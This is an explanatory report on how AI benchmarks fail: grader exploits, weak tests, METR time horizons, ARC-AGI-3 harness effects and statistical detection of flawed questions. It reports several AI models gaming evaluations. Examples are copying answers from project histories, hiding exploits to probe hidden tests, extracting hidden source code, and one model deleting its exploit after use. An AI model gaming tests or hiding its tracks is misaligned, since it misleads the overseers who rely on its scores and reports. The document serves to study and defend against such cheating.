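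The BenchJack paper does cite cases of real cheating. A model called IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. Excluding those answers lowers its score to about 61%, though it might have solved some of those tasks without copying. This is evidence of copying, which is easier than altering a grader and gives the agent a real solution to submit. BenchJack's ability to forge scores on the ten benchmarks is not enough reason to discount every score reported on them.

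Developers could instead inspect the logs of high-scoring runs. Wang and colleagues prefer to fix benchmarks in advance because programs that look for cheating in logs are unreliable and cost money for every run they inspect. They also cite an Anthropic report of a model that deleted its exploit after using it. Checking logs still seems worthwhile because, unlike fixing benchmarks in advance, it can show what a model did.

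### Checklists for benchmark builders

Wang and colleagues turned their eight classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions for people who build benchmarks. One involves running an agent that submits empty answers to every task. If the agent earns any points, the scoring has a flaw.

This test would have caught a problem in τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned nothing scored 38% on its airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. Some of the customers' requests are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counted an empty response as a correct refusal.

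An agent can get those points without breaking into anything, so better isolation wouldn't help. Zhu and colleagues build their Agentic Benchmark Checklist around two requirements. Outcome validity means that a positive result shows the agent completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. BenchJack mostly attacks outcome validity, so a benchmark that resists it may still measure the wrong ability, as BBQ seems to.

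Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used benchmarks to write their checklist and then applied it to ten. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven in task validity, and all ten in how they reported results. Faulty text matching raised scores on WebArena by 5.2%, while weak tests raised the success rate on KernelBench, which asks for fast code for graphics chips, by 31 percentage points. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points, a reduction that security experts confirmed.

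This checklist covers more than BenchJack does, but it takes more human work and depends on people applying it honestly. *Automating ML for Science* (October 2026) applies the checklist to its own benchmark, in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results in science. The agents can't see the final test data, and a separate agent calculates the scores. In its self-assessment, the paper also reports that the benchmark lacks a comparison with human researchers.

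### TestJack writes new tests for each submission

A secure grader can still give points for incomplete work if its tests check too little. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, published a method for finding such cases in October 2026. Three of the six also worked on BenchJack. TestJack examines code that a benchmark has already accepted and tries to write a test that the code should pass but doesn't:

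1. An AI agent splits the task description into separate requirements and looks for any that the submission may have missed.
2. It writes a test for a suspected fault and runs it on the benchmark's reference solution. The test is usable only if the reference passes.
3. It runs the test on the submission.
4. If the submission fails, another agent compares the test with the task description, and rejects the test if it demands something the description doesn't ask for.

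One valid failed test is enough to refute a submission. Checking tests against the reference solution guards against incorrect tests. Comparing them with the description guards against penalising an agent for solving the problem differently, which was a common fault in the SWE-bench tests.

One SWE-bench Pro task asked the agent to change Navidrome, a music server, so that it records which image files belong to each album. The instructions called for a new database column to store the files' locations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code to collect the file names but never created the column, so the program had nowhere to save them. The official test passed the submission because it checked only the collecting, while TestJack's test checked for the column.

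| Benchmark | Accepted submissions | Refuted | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| Total | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

The total mostly reflects DeepSWE, which accounts for 1,240 of the 1,545 refuted submissions. On the other four benchmarks together, the share was 18.6%. The SWE-Marathon figures come from only two tasks. The benchmarks also can't be ranked fairly from these rows, because GPT-5.6 Sol made all the submissions to Verified and Pro, while several models contributed to the others.

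### How wrong is a refuted solution?

The result for DeepSWE is surprising because Datacurve's own check had found that DeepSWE's tests accepted only 0.3% of wrong solutions. TestJack's figures imply a rate of 27%, assuming that all 3,388 submissions the tests rejected were wrong. Adding the 1,240 accepted submissions that TestJack refuted gives a total of 4,628 wrong solutions.

The two audits probably meant different things by "wrong". Datacurve checked whether a solution worked, whereas TestJack looks for any requirement that a solution fails to meet. One DeepSWE task required solutions to send certain protected cookies (small pieces of data that websites store) only over HTTPS. One submission also sent them over another kind of encrypted connection, which breaks the instructions, but many reviewers would consider it minor. So the 43.5% is better read as the share of accepted solutions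 with a demonstrable fault than as the share that are useless.

A refutation also doesn't show that a model cheated. In another task, from Open Library, a submission always reported one failure, no matter how many records were in conflict. This looks like code written to satisfy the only case in the official test. But the instructions described the example as recording "one failure", and Yao and colleagues make no claim about the model's intent.

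TestJack can only lower success rates, because it examines only accepted submissions. Correct solutions that overly strict tests rejected stay rejected. OpenAI found many such tests in SWE-bench Pro, so the corrected rate of 36.4% may be too low. TestJack can also miss faults. If the reference solution lacks something the description requires, it fails a valid test for that requirement, and TestJack discards the test.

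### A cheaper version and ambiguous instructions

Auditing every submission is expensive, so Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper method on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. It writes some tests from the task alone, audits up to three randomly chosen submissions per task, and runs all the resulting tests on the remaining submissions. This cost $4,037, or 84.6% less than the full audit. It also refuted 72.4% of the submissions that the full audit had refuted, but only 49.2% of its refutations matched the full audit's. It refuted 64% of the accepted submissions, compared with 43% for the full audit.

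Yao and colleagues blame most of the disagreement on ambiguous task descriptions, which they found in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. One task concerns a monitoring tool that declares a website recovered after two successful checks in a row. The reference solution resets its counter before reporting the recovery, so it reports a count of 0. All seven submissions reported 2. The instructions allow either, but a test based on the reference solution fails all seven.

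Their rule for such cases is to blame the description if it doesn't state the requirement and more than half of the models skip it. This avoids penalizing models for failing to guess a requirement, but it also excuses an oversight that most of them share. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that some requirements in this group may be clear.

The paper also compares the cheaper method with SWE-ABS, which strengthens a benchmark's tests before seeing any submissions. SWE-ABS caught only 9.9% of the submissions that the full audit had refuted, and about the same share of SWE-ABS's own refutations matched the audit's. This is good evidence that looking at submissions reveals more faults, although the comparison assumes that TestJack's own audit is correct.

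A test suite that grows with each submission makes scores harder to compare over time. A solution accepted in June may fail a test written in October, so the organisers have to keep old submissions and rerun them. Until somebody audits a new model's submissions, the added tests target only other models' mistakes. This is a milder form of the unfairness that Bowman and Dahl saw in adversarial benchmarks, and auditing every model's submissions equally would mostly remove it.

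### Security tests that go out of date

Even a secure benchmark with thorough tests can become irrelevant. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that this happens especially fast in computer security, where developers keep fixing old vulnerabilities and attackers keep finding new kinds. Researchers used intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although the data became obsolete within two years.

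Abdelnabi and colleagues expect the same to happen to CyberGym, which contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities, and Cybench, which has 40 hacking challenges. Models trained later will have seen published fixes and explanations, so their scores will rise, and the tests won't include newer kinds of vulnerability. They base this on precedent and don't measure how quickly either benchmark is ageing.

They propose treating a security benchmark like a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. Organisers would keep a stable set of tasks for comparing results across years and add a changing set based on recent vulnerabilities. AI agents could write some of the new tasks, which would be cheaper than hiring experts. But if the agent writing the tasks misses the same vulnerabilities as the model being tested, the benchmark will gradually narrow to those that both can already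 find.

Statisticians can replace goods in a price index without losing the trend because they price the old and new baskets in the same period. Benchmark organisers could similarly run the same models on the old and new tasks before retiring the old ones.

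## One model, several scores: METR's time horizon and ARC-AGI-3

Even when a test has sound tasks and a secure grader, evaluators have to choose some of its rules, and the score can depend heavily on those choices. In June 2026 the nonprofit METR published three time-horizon estimates for one OpenAI model, and the largest was more than 20 times the smallest. On 3 September ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, reported that another OpenAI model had scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test.

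### From passes and failures to hours

METR reports a model's ability as a length of time instead of a percentage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works, since the model is usually several times faster than a person.

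Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can grade all of them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals averaging about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks under conditions similar to the models'. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates.

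METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at each of three lengths of task. It passes 18 times on one-hour tasks, 10 times on four-hour tasks and twice on 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 9 to 1, then even, then 1 to 9, so they fall by a factor of nine each time the length quadruples. The curve through these success rates crosses 50% at four hours, which is the agent's 50% horizon, and 80% at about 1 hour 40 minutes.

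A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it put at around 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Three ways to count cheating

METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

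METR normally counts such attempts as failures. This time it also published the results of two other rules:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work.

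The hypothetical agent shows how the rule can move the horizon so far. Suppose that in 18 of its 30 failures, the agent cheated and the grader passed it, but human reviewers changed the pass to a failure.

| Task length | Honest passes | Cheating | Honest failures | Success rate if cheating fails | If discarded | If it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18 | 2 | 0 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
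| 4 hours | 10 | 8 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 90% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10% | 17% | 50% |
| **50% horizon** | | | | **4 hours** | **about 8 hours** | **about 16 hours** |

All three rules involve a guess about what the agent would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting cheating as failure assumes it would have failed every time, which is too harsh if it cheated on tasks it could have solved anyway, as Claude Opus 4.8 apparently often did on SWE-bench Pro. Discarding the attempts assumes the agent would have done as well on them as on its other attempts at tasks of that length, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when stuck. Counting cheating as success treats breaking the test as equivalent to doing the work.

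METR considered none of the three figures robust. They depend on how well METR detects cheating, because a cheating attempt that its software and human reviewers miss counts as a success under every rule. Discarding attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The 270-hour figure is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have changed all three figures.

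METR concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this conclusion, which may well be right, on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the general trend in AI rather than on its own measurement. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

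METR's usual rule put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If METR had published only that figure, readers would not have seen how much it depended on how METR treated cheating.

### Running out of long tasks

Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it therefore gave the model's time horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

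Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it solves. Without enough failures, METR can't tell where the curve crosses 50%. With only five tasks at the top, a single broken one could change the success rate there by 20 percentage points. Running each task six times helps less than one might expect, because a model often gets the same result every time.

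The problem had appeared before Mythos. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she noted that the human times for long tasks are also more often guesses. A time horizon has no maximum, so it can keep rising after the tasks are nearly saturated. The main warning is a wider interval, which people who share a screenshot of the chart can easily miss.

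Even the relative difficulty of short and long tasks on METR's scale depends on a modelling choice. METR's curve assumes that a tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount at any task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, although the assumption held fairly well elsewhere. A model can therefore get from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes with much less improvement than it needs to get from 30 minutes to five hours.

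METR has revised its own measurements too. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks and different testing software, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR (2026) reported that the new figures mostly fell within the old intervals. In March it corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. These revisions suggest that METR checks its work, but they also mean that anyone comparing two horizons has to know which version each came from.

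### Longer and messier work

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks far longer than the original ones and others that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

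Longer tasks address the shortage at the top of the scale. The open-ended ones respond to an older criticism, that METR's tasks are too unlike real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes this argument and also objects that the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR accepts the first point, saying that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work and that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests. The new tasks should be closer to real research, but they make the result also depend on who decides whether an evaluation is useful.

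Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points to data from inside OpenAI and Google that suggest much shorter time horizons on those companies' actual work than on METR's tasks. The two kinds of figure come from different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that METR miscalculated. But it is a good reason not to use METR's chart alone to predict when AI will do a company's research. The chart has still become a common standard, and in April The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting to outdo each other's time horizons.

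### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, measures the ability to learn an unfamiliar game. Each game is turn-based and has several levels on a two-dimensional grid. The player gets no explanation of the rules or the goal, so a model has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what to aim for, and plan how to get there.

A model's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. People can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

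Anyone can play 25 demonstration games online, but the official scores come from a "Semi-Private" set. MindStudio, a software company, explains that ARC Prize runs these tests itself on games that aren't public. A developer therefore can't practise on the official games or report a favourable run of its own as an official result. Like GSM1k's questions, the games are only partly secret, because they are usually sent to commercial developers' servers during testing.

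### What should a model remember?

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attributed much of the low score to the harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning but kept its past moves and some brief notes. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts.

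Bigio and Sanders changed both settings. They let Sol keep its reasoning, and they replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary when the record gets too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. The result was good evidence that memory mattered, but it could not replace an official score, because OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result and ran the test itself on games that anyone can study.

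ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on the Semi-Private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps its private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks:

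| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's worst score with the Provider Adapter was 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run. Changing how much Astra reasoned hardly affected its score with the Provider Adapter but greatly affected it with the Standard harness, perhaps because Astra had to reconstruct its understanding of the game so often with that harness.

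ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal conditions. The model receives everything it needs to solve a game and must decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to succeed this way. OpenAI argues that its models learn during training to rely on their earlier reasoning and that people use them with access to it in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test without that access measures a product OpenAI doesn't sell.

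OpenAI has the better argument about whether Astra can play these games. The human testers had no written notes, but they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The Standard harness is better suited to comparing companies, because otherwise each provider's own memory system would be part of the comparison. ARC Prize also can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves, so it can't check exactly what the model carries from one turn to the next. Identical conditions still don't guarantee a fair comparison, since a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning may lose more without it than a rival does.

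ARC Prize's official run confirmed that Astra could reach 99.9% on games that the public hadn't seen. It couldn't establish which harness was the right one, and ARC Prize now publishes the results from both with separate labels. People sometimes quote the scores without those labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and admits that TNW did too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still an enormous improvement over Sol, but it leaves plenty of room for further progress, whereas 99.9% means that the test is saturated.

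### Smaller effects on ordinary benchmarks

The harness also matters on tests with more conventional rules. Epoch AI found that changing it moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. By comparison, the record on that benchmark rose by six points in the half-year before OpenAI abandoned it.

Agents are especially sensitive to the harness because it supplies their tools as well as their instructions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI tried various prompts and settings with one of OpenAI's open models and got average scores between 74% and 80%. With so few questions, that range could be due to chance. But the software used to connect to a model can matter a great deal. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench, the customer-service test,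 between its own interface and the one many evaluators use.

Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading commercial products, such as Claude Code, to find out how much the best systems can do. Tailoring a harness to each model is risky because evaluators may keep adjusting it until the score on that particular test goes up. Even a standard harness can change. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its own for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so part of the difference between scores from before and after the upgrade may come from the harness rather than the models.

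### Choosing the rule before the test

Using a single protocol makes scores comparable but hides how much they depend on the protocol. Before September, readers of the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard saw low scores and could reasonably conclude that the models were bad at learning games. Publishing several scores corrects that impression, but it also lets people quote whichever score they like. Publishing three figures for Sol, as METR did, is more honest than publishing one, but readers can't tell from the figures which to use.

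Which score to use depends on the decision. A company choosing an agent for its programmers should want results from the harness they will use. Someone assessing a dangerous ability should care more about the highest credible score, because a low estimate of what a model can do could understate the harm.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would need them if METR discarded the cheating attempts or counted them as successes, but not if it counted them as failures. The developer would save money if they were counted as failures, so the promise means little unless the developer specifies before the test how cheating attempts will be counted.

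## Statistical signs that a test still informs: item response models and the Stanford flaw study

A scoring rule fixed in advance makes results comparable, but it doesn't keep a benchmark useful after the questions become too easy for the leading models. The critics in the earlier cases read questions, attacked graders and searched logs. Critics can also find evidence in a table of results with a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for right or wrong. Exam statisticians have analyzed such tables for decades, and AI researchers have started to use their methods.

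### How much of a lead is luck

If a model scores 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The score would typically change by about this much if the organisers had chosen 500 other tasks of the same kind. About 95% of the time, the error is less than twice that.

Each model's score has its own error, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and a lead of less than five points could easily be luck. When both models take the same tasks, though, comparing them task by task is better. Suppose model B scores 82% and model A scores 80%, a lead of ten tasks. If B alone passed 30 tasks and A alone passed 20, the lead means little, because two equally good models would split 50 such tasks at least that unevenly about one time in five. If B passed everything A passed and ten more tasks, the lead means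 more, because two equally good models would produce such a one-sided result only about one time in 500.

None of this accounts for faults in the test. A wrong answer key or a different harness can change a score by much more than 1.8 points.

### Questions that have become too easy

A standard error treats all questions alike, but a question that every leading model gets right can't help to rank them. Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate how useful each question is. The two-parameter version is

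P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model answers a question (an item) correctly, and θ is the model's ability. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale as ability, so a model has an even chance of answering correctly when θ equals b. The item's discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, applies the same formula to attacks on AI systems. A weak attack that nearly every model resists is an easy item, and it reveals very little about which leading model is safest.

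The information an item provides about ability is a²P(1 − P). A test's information is the sum of its items' information, and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of that sum.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer, if a = 1 | Information, if a = 1 | Information, if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.42 |
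| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.01 |

With a = 1, 100 questions at a model's own level give total information of 25 and a standard error of 0.2. For a model three units above the questions, the same precision requires 553 questions, about 5.5 times as many.

Doubling a question's discrimination makes it four times as informative about models whose ability matches its difficulty, but the last column shows that it becomes less informative than the original question about models two or three units above that level. The questions that best separate today's models may therefore be the first to become useless.

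The formula is symmetrical, so a question three units too hard is as uninformative as one three units too easy. An exam that every model fails therefore can't rank them, just like an exam that every model passes. Adaptive testing chooses each new question to give the most information at the current estimate of a model's ability. This avoids wasting time on uninformative questions, but people still have to write harder ones when the supply runs out.

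### How many benchmarks have saturated?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best model and the fifth best, divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 if the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its error. On 29 of the benchmarks, slightly under half, it was at least 0.7, which they call high saturation, and on 14 of those it was at least 0.9. Saturation is therefore very common, but not quite the norm that Lotfi and colleagues took it to be.

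The count depends a lot on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error. They replaced each benchmark's size with its square root, because otherwise a few huge benchmarks would have had tiny errors and rarely counted as saturated. For a test of 500 tasks on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 92%, the index is high (0.85) with an effective size of √500, or about 22, but low (0.02) with the real size.

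A check they reported shows the same sensitivity. When they used the full sizes, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category out of five. The study is good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but much weaker evidence that the share is about half.

The index also ignores how high the scores are, so five models tied at 30% look the same as five tied at 97%. Akhtar and colleagues call a tie at low scores stagnation and concede that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. The difference matters when deciding whether to retire a test, because a stagnated test may separate models again after the next technical advance.

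Their other findings are suggestive at best:

- Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. The trend with age was not statistically significant.
- Larger tests were less saturated. Some of this follows from the formula, because a larger test has a smaller error and so a lower index for the same gap.
- Private tests did no better than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, which is too few to conclude that secrecy doesn't help.
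- Expert-written tests had lower saturation than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

Estimates of how long a benchmark lasts also vary. Epoch AI gives a typical life of one to three years, though it may be shorter in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which warns of tests meant to last for years that "are saturated in months".

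### Questions that weak models get right

Answer patterns can also point to individual broken tasks. The right answer to the bakery problem from the start is three boxes of 12 rolls, or 36. Imagine that the answer on file is 3, because whoever wrote the key counted boxes. A weak model that forgets the last step will answer 3 and get the point, while a strong one will answer 36 and lose it. The results for 40 models might look like this:

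| | Sound question | Question with the wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Passes among the 20 strongest models | 18 | 4 |
| Passes among the 20 weakest models | 8 | 12 |
| Correlation between being strong and passing | 0.52 | −0.41 |

Nobody has to read the second question to see that something is odd about it.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, turned this idea into a systematic search at Stanford University. They started from the usual practice of reporting a model's average score. Using that average to measure ability assumes that it captures everything the answers can reveal about ability. If that is true, and if a model's answers to different questions are otherwise independent, there is only one underlying ability, and every question must follow the Rasch model, an item response model in which all items have the same discrimination.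 The chance of success then rises with ability on every question, so models that pass one question should be more likely to pass any other. A question that breaks this pattern is suspect.

The researchers measured the pattern in three ways. Item-total correlation compares the models' results on one question with their total scores. Tetrachoric correlation compares two questions at a time. It assumes that a model passes a question when a hidden continuous quantity exceeds a cut-off, and it estimates how closely the hidden quantities for the two questions move together. For each question, the researchers averaged this correlation over all the other questions. Item scalability adds up a question's associations with the rest of the test and compares the sum with what chance would produce.

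To test these signals, Truong and colleagues used 997 GSM8K problems, 88 of which had been marked as faulty in an earlier revision of the test. Reviewing the problems from most to least suspicious uncovered the faulty ones sooner than two simpler methods did. Each signal missed some faulty problems that the others flagged.

### What the experts found

The main study covered nine benchmarks in school mathematics, medicine, general knowledge, AI safety and Thai-language exams, with answers from 40 to 91 models on each. The researchers ranked the questions by tetrachoric correlation and gave the 50 most suspicious from each benchmark to a reviewer. These included two licensed medical professionals, a native Thai speaker, and one of the authors of AIR-Bench, the safety benchmark. Some of the faults they confirmed:

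| Benchmark | Question | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | The price of a $20,000 car after falling 21% a year for three years | The key subtracts $4,200 each year to get $7,400, but a yearly fall of 21% leaves about $9,861 |
| GSM8K | The total cost of some ice creams | The grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00" |
| AIR-Bench | A slang request for a story about a scheming "bird" who runs a company | Models that took the woman for an actual bird scored better |
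| ThaiExam | How many nouns a passage contains | Scanning probably turned the Thai numeral 7 into a 3, so the right option disappeared |
| MMLU, econometrics | What to conclude in a variation on "question 21" | The test doesn't include question 21 |

On the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 flagged questions were faulty, a precision of 84%. Stanford HAI's news report on the study, *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), wrongly gives this maximum as the result for all nine benchmarks. It also says that as many as one in 20 benchmarks are invalid, but the paper's figure of about 5% refers to questions in GSM8K.

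The precision means more next to the success rate of picking questions at random. For GSM8K, there is a rough figure. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 problems, and people who checked the same problems judged about 30 of them invalid. Nearly all of those were grading faults like the one with "$7.00", which the earlier revision hadn't counted. A reviewer picking blindly from a test like that would be right about 30% of the time, so even 84% would be less than three times better. (The flaws that o1 reported were nearly always real, with a precision of 98%, though on only one benchmark.)

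A few bad questions can matter a lot when scores are close. Truong and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, which rose from third from bottom to second place on GSM8K after the earlier revision. According to Stanford HAI, most benchmark developers responded to the study by agreeing that tests should be more reliable, but they were often reluctant to commit to maintaining their own.

### When the flag is wrong

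A sound question can break the pattern because it measures something else. If a test has 95 arithmetic problems and five geometry problems, and the models that are best at arithmetic happen to be poor at geometry, the geometry problems will correlate negatively with the rest. Truong and colleagues show mathematically that when a test measures several abilities, correlations can be negative even if every question is sound. An organiser who deleted all the flagged questions without reading them would make the test look more consistent but cover less. Bowman and Dahl worried about a similar narrowing when adversarial writers keep only the questions that one model fails.

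Strong models may also share a weakness. A riddle with one changed detail could fool models that recognise the original and answer from memory, while weaker models that have never seen it reason from the wording they are given. Such a riddle would be a good test question, and possibly a very useful one.

Chance can also make a correlation negative. With 40 models, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.16, so a question whose true correlation is 0.1 will appear negative roughly a quarter of the time. Models also resemble each other far more than human students do, because many share training data and designs, so 40 of them may provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of unrelated models. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Two of their nine benchmarks, ThaiExam and AIR-Bench, had only about 40.

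This requirement makes the method hard to use on a new test. FrontierMath, for example, launched with results from only six models, which failed almost every problem.

The statistics can pick out a question only if some models pass it and others fail, so they also miss some of the worst faults. If every agent fails a SWE-bench task because the hidden test requires a function name that the task never mentions, the task's column in the table contains only zeros, just as it would for a very hard task, and correlates with nothing. A test that accepts any code produces a column of ones and looks like a very easy task.

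### One scale for old and new tests

Item response models can also put AI models that never took the same test on one scale, because they estimate difficulty separately from ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same approach to data that Epoch AI keeps up to date. Its formula is the one above with whole benchmarks in place of single questions, so each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and a model's expected score depends on how far its ability exceeds the difficulty.

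In a small made-up example, both tests have a slope of 0.1 and the old test has a difficulty of 120:

| | Score on the old test | Score on the new test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested | 120 |
| Model B | 88% | 50% | 140 |
| Model C | not tested | 88% | 160 |

Model B connects the two tests. Its 88% on the old test places it 20 points above that test's difficulty, at 140. It scores 50% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is also 140. Model C scores 88% on the new test, which places it 20 points above B, at 160. C would be expected to score 98% on the old test, where it would be hard to tell apart from any better model.

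The link can also spread an error in one model's score to other models' ratings. Suppose B had memorised some answers to the old test and would have scored only 73% without them. Correcting for this would lower B's ability to about 130, the new test's difficulty to 130, and C's rating to 150, although C never saw the leaked questions. In the real index, many models connect each pair of tests, so one inflated score distorts the ratings much less. Leaks that help most of a generation of models would be harder to notice.

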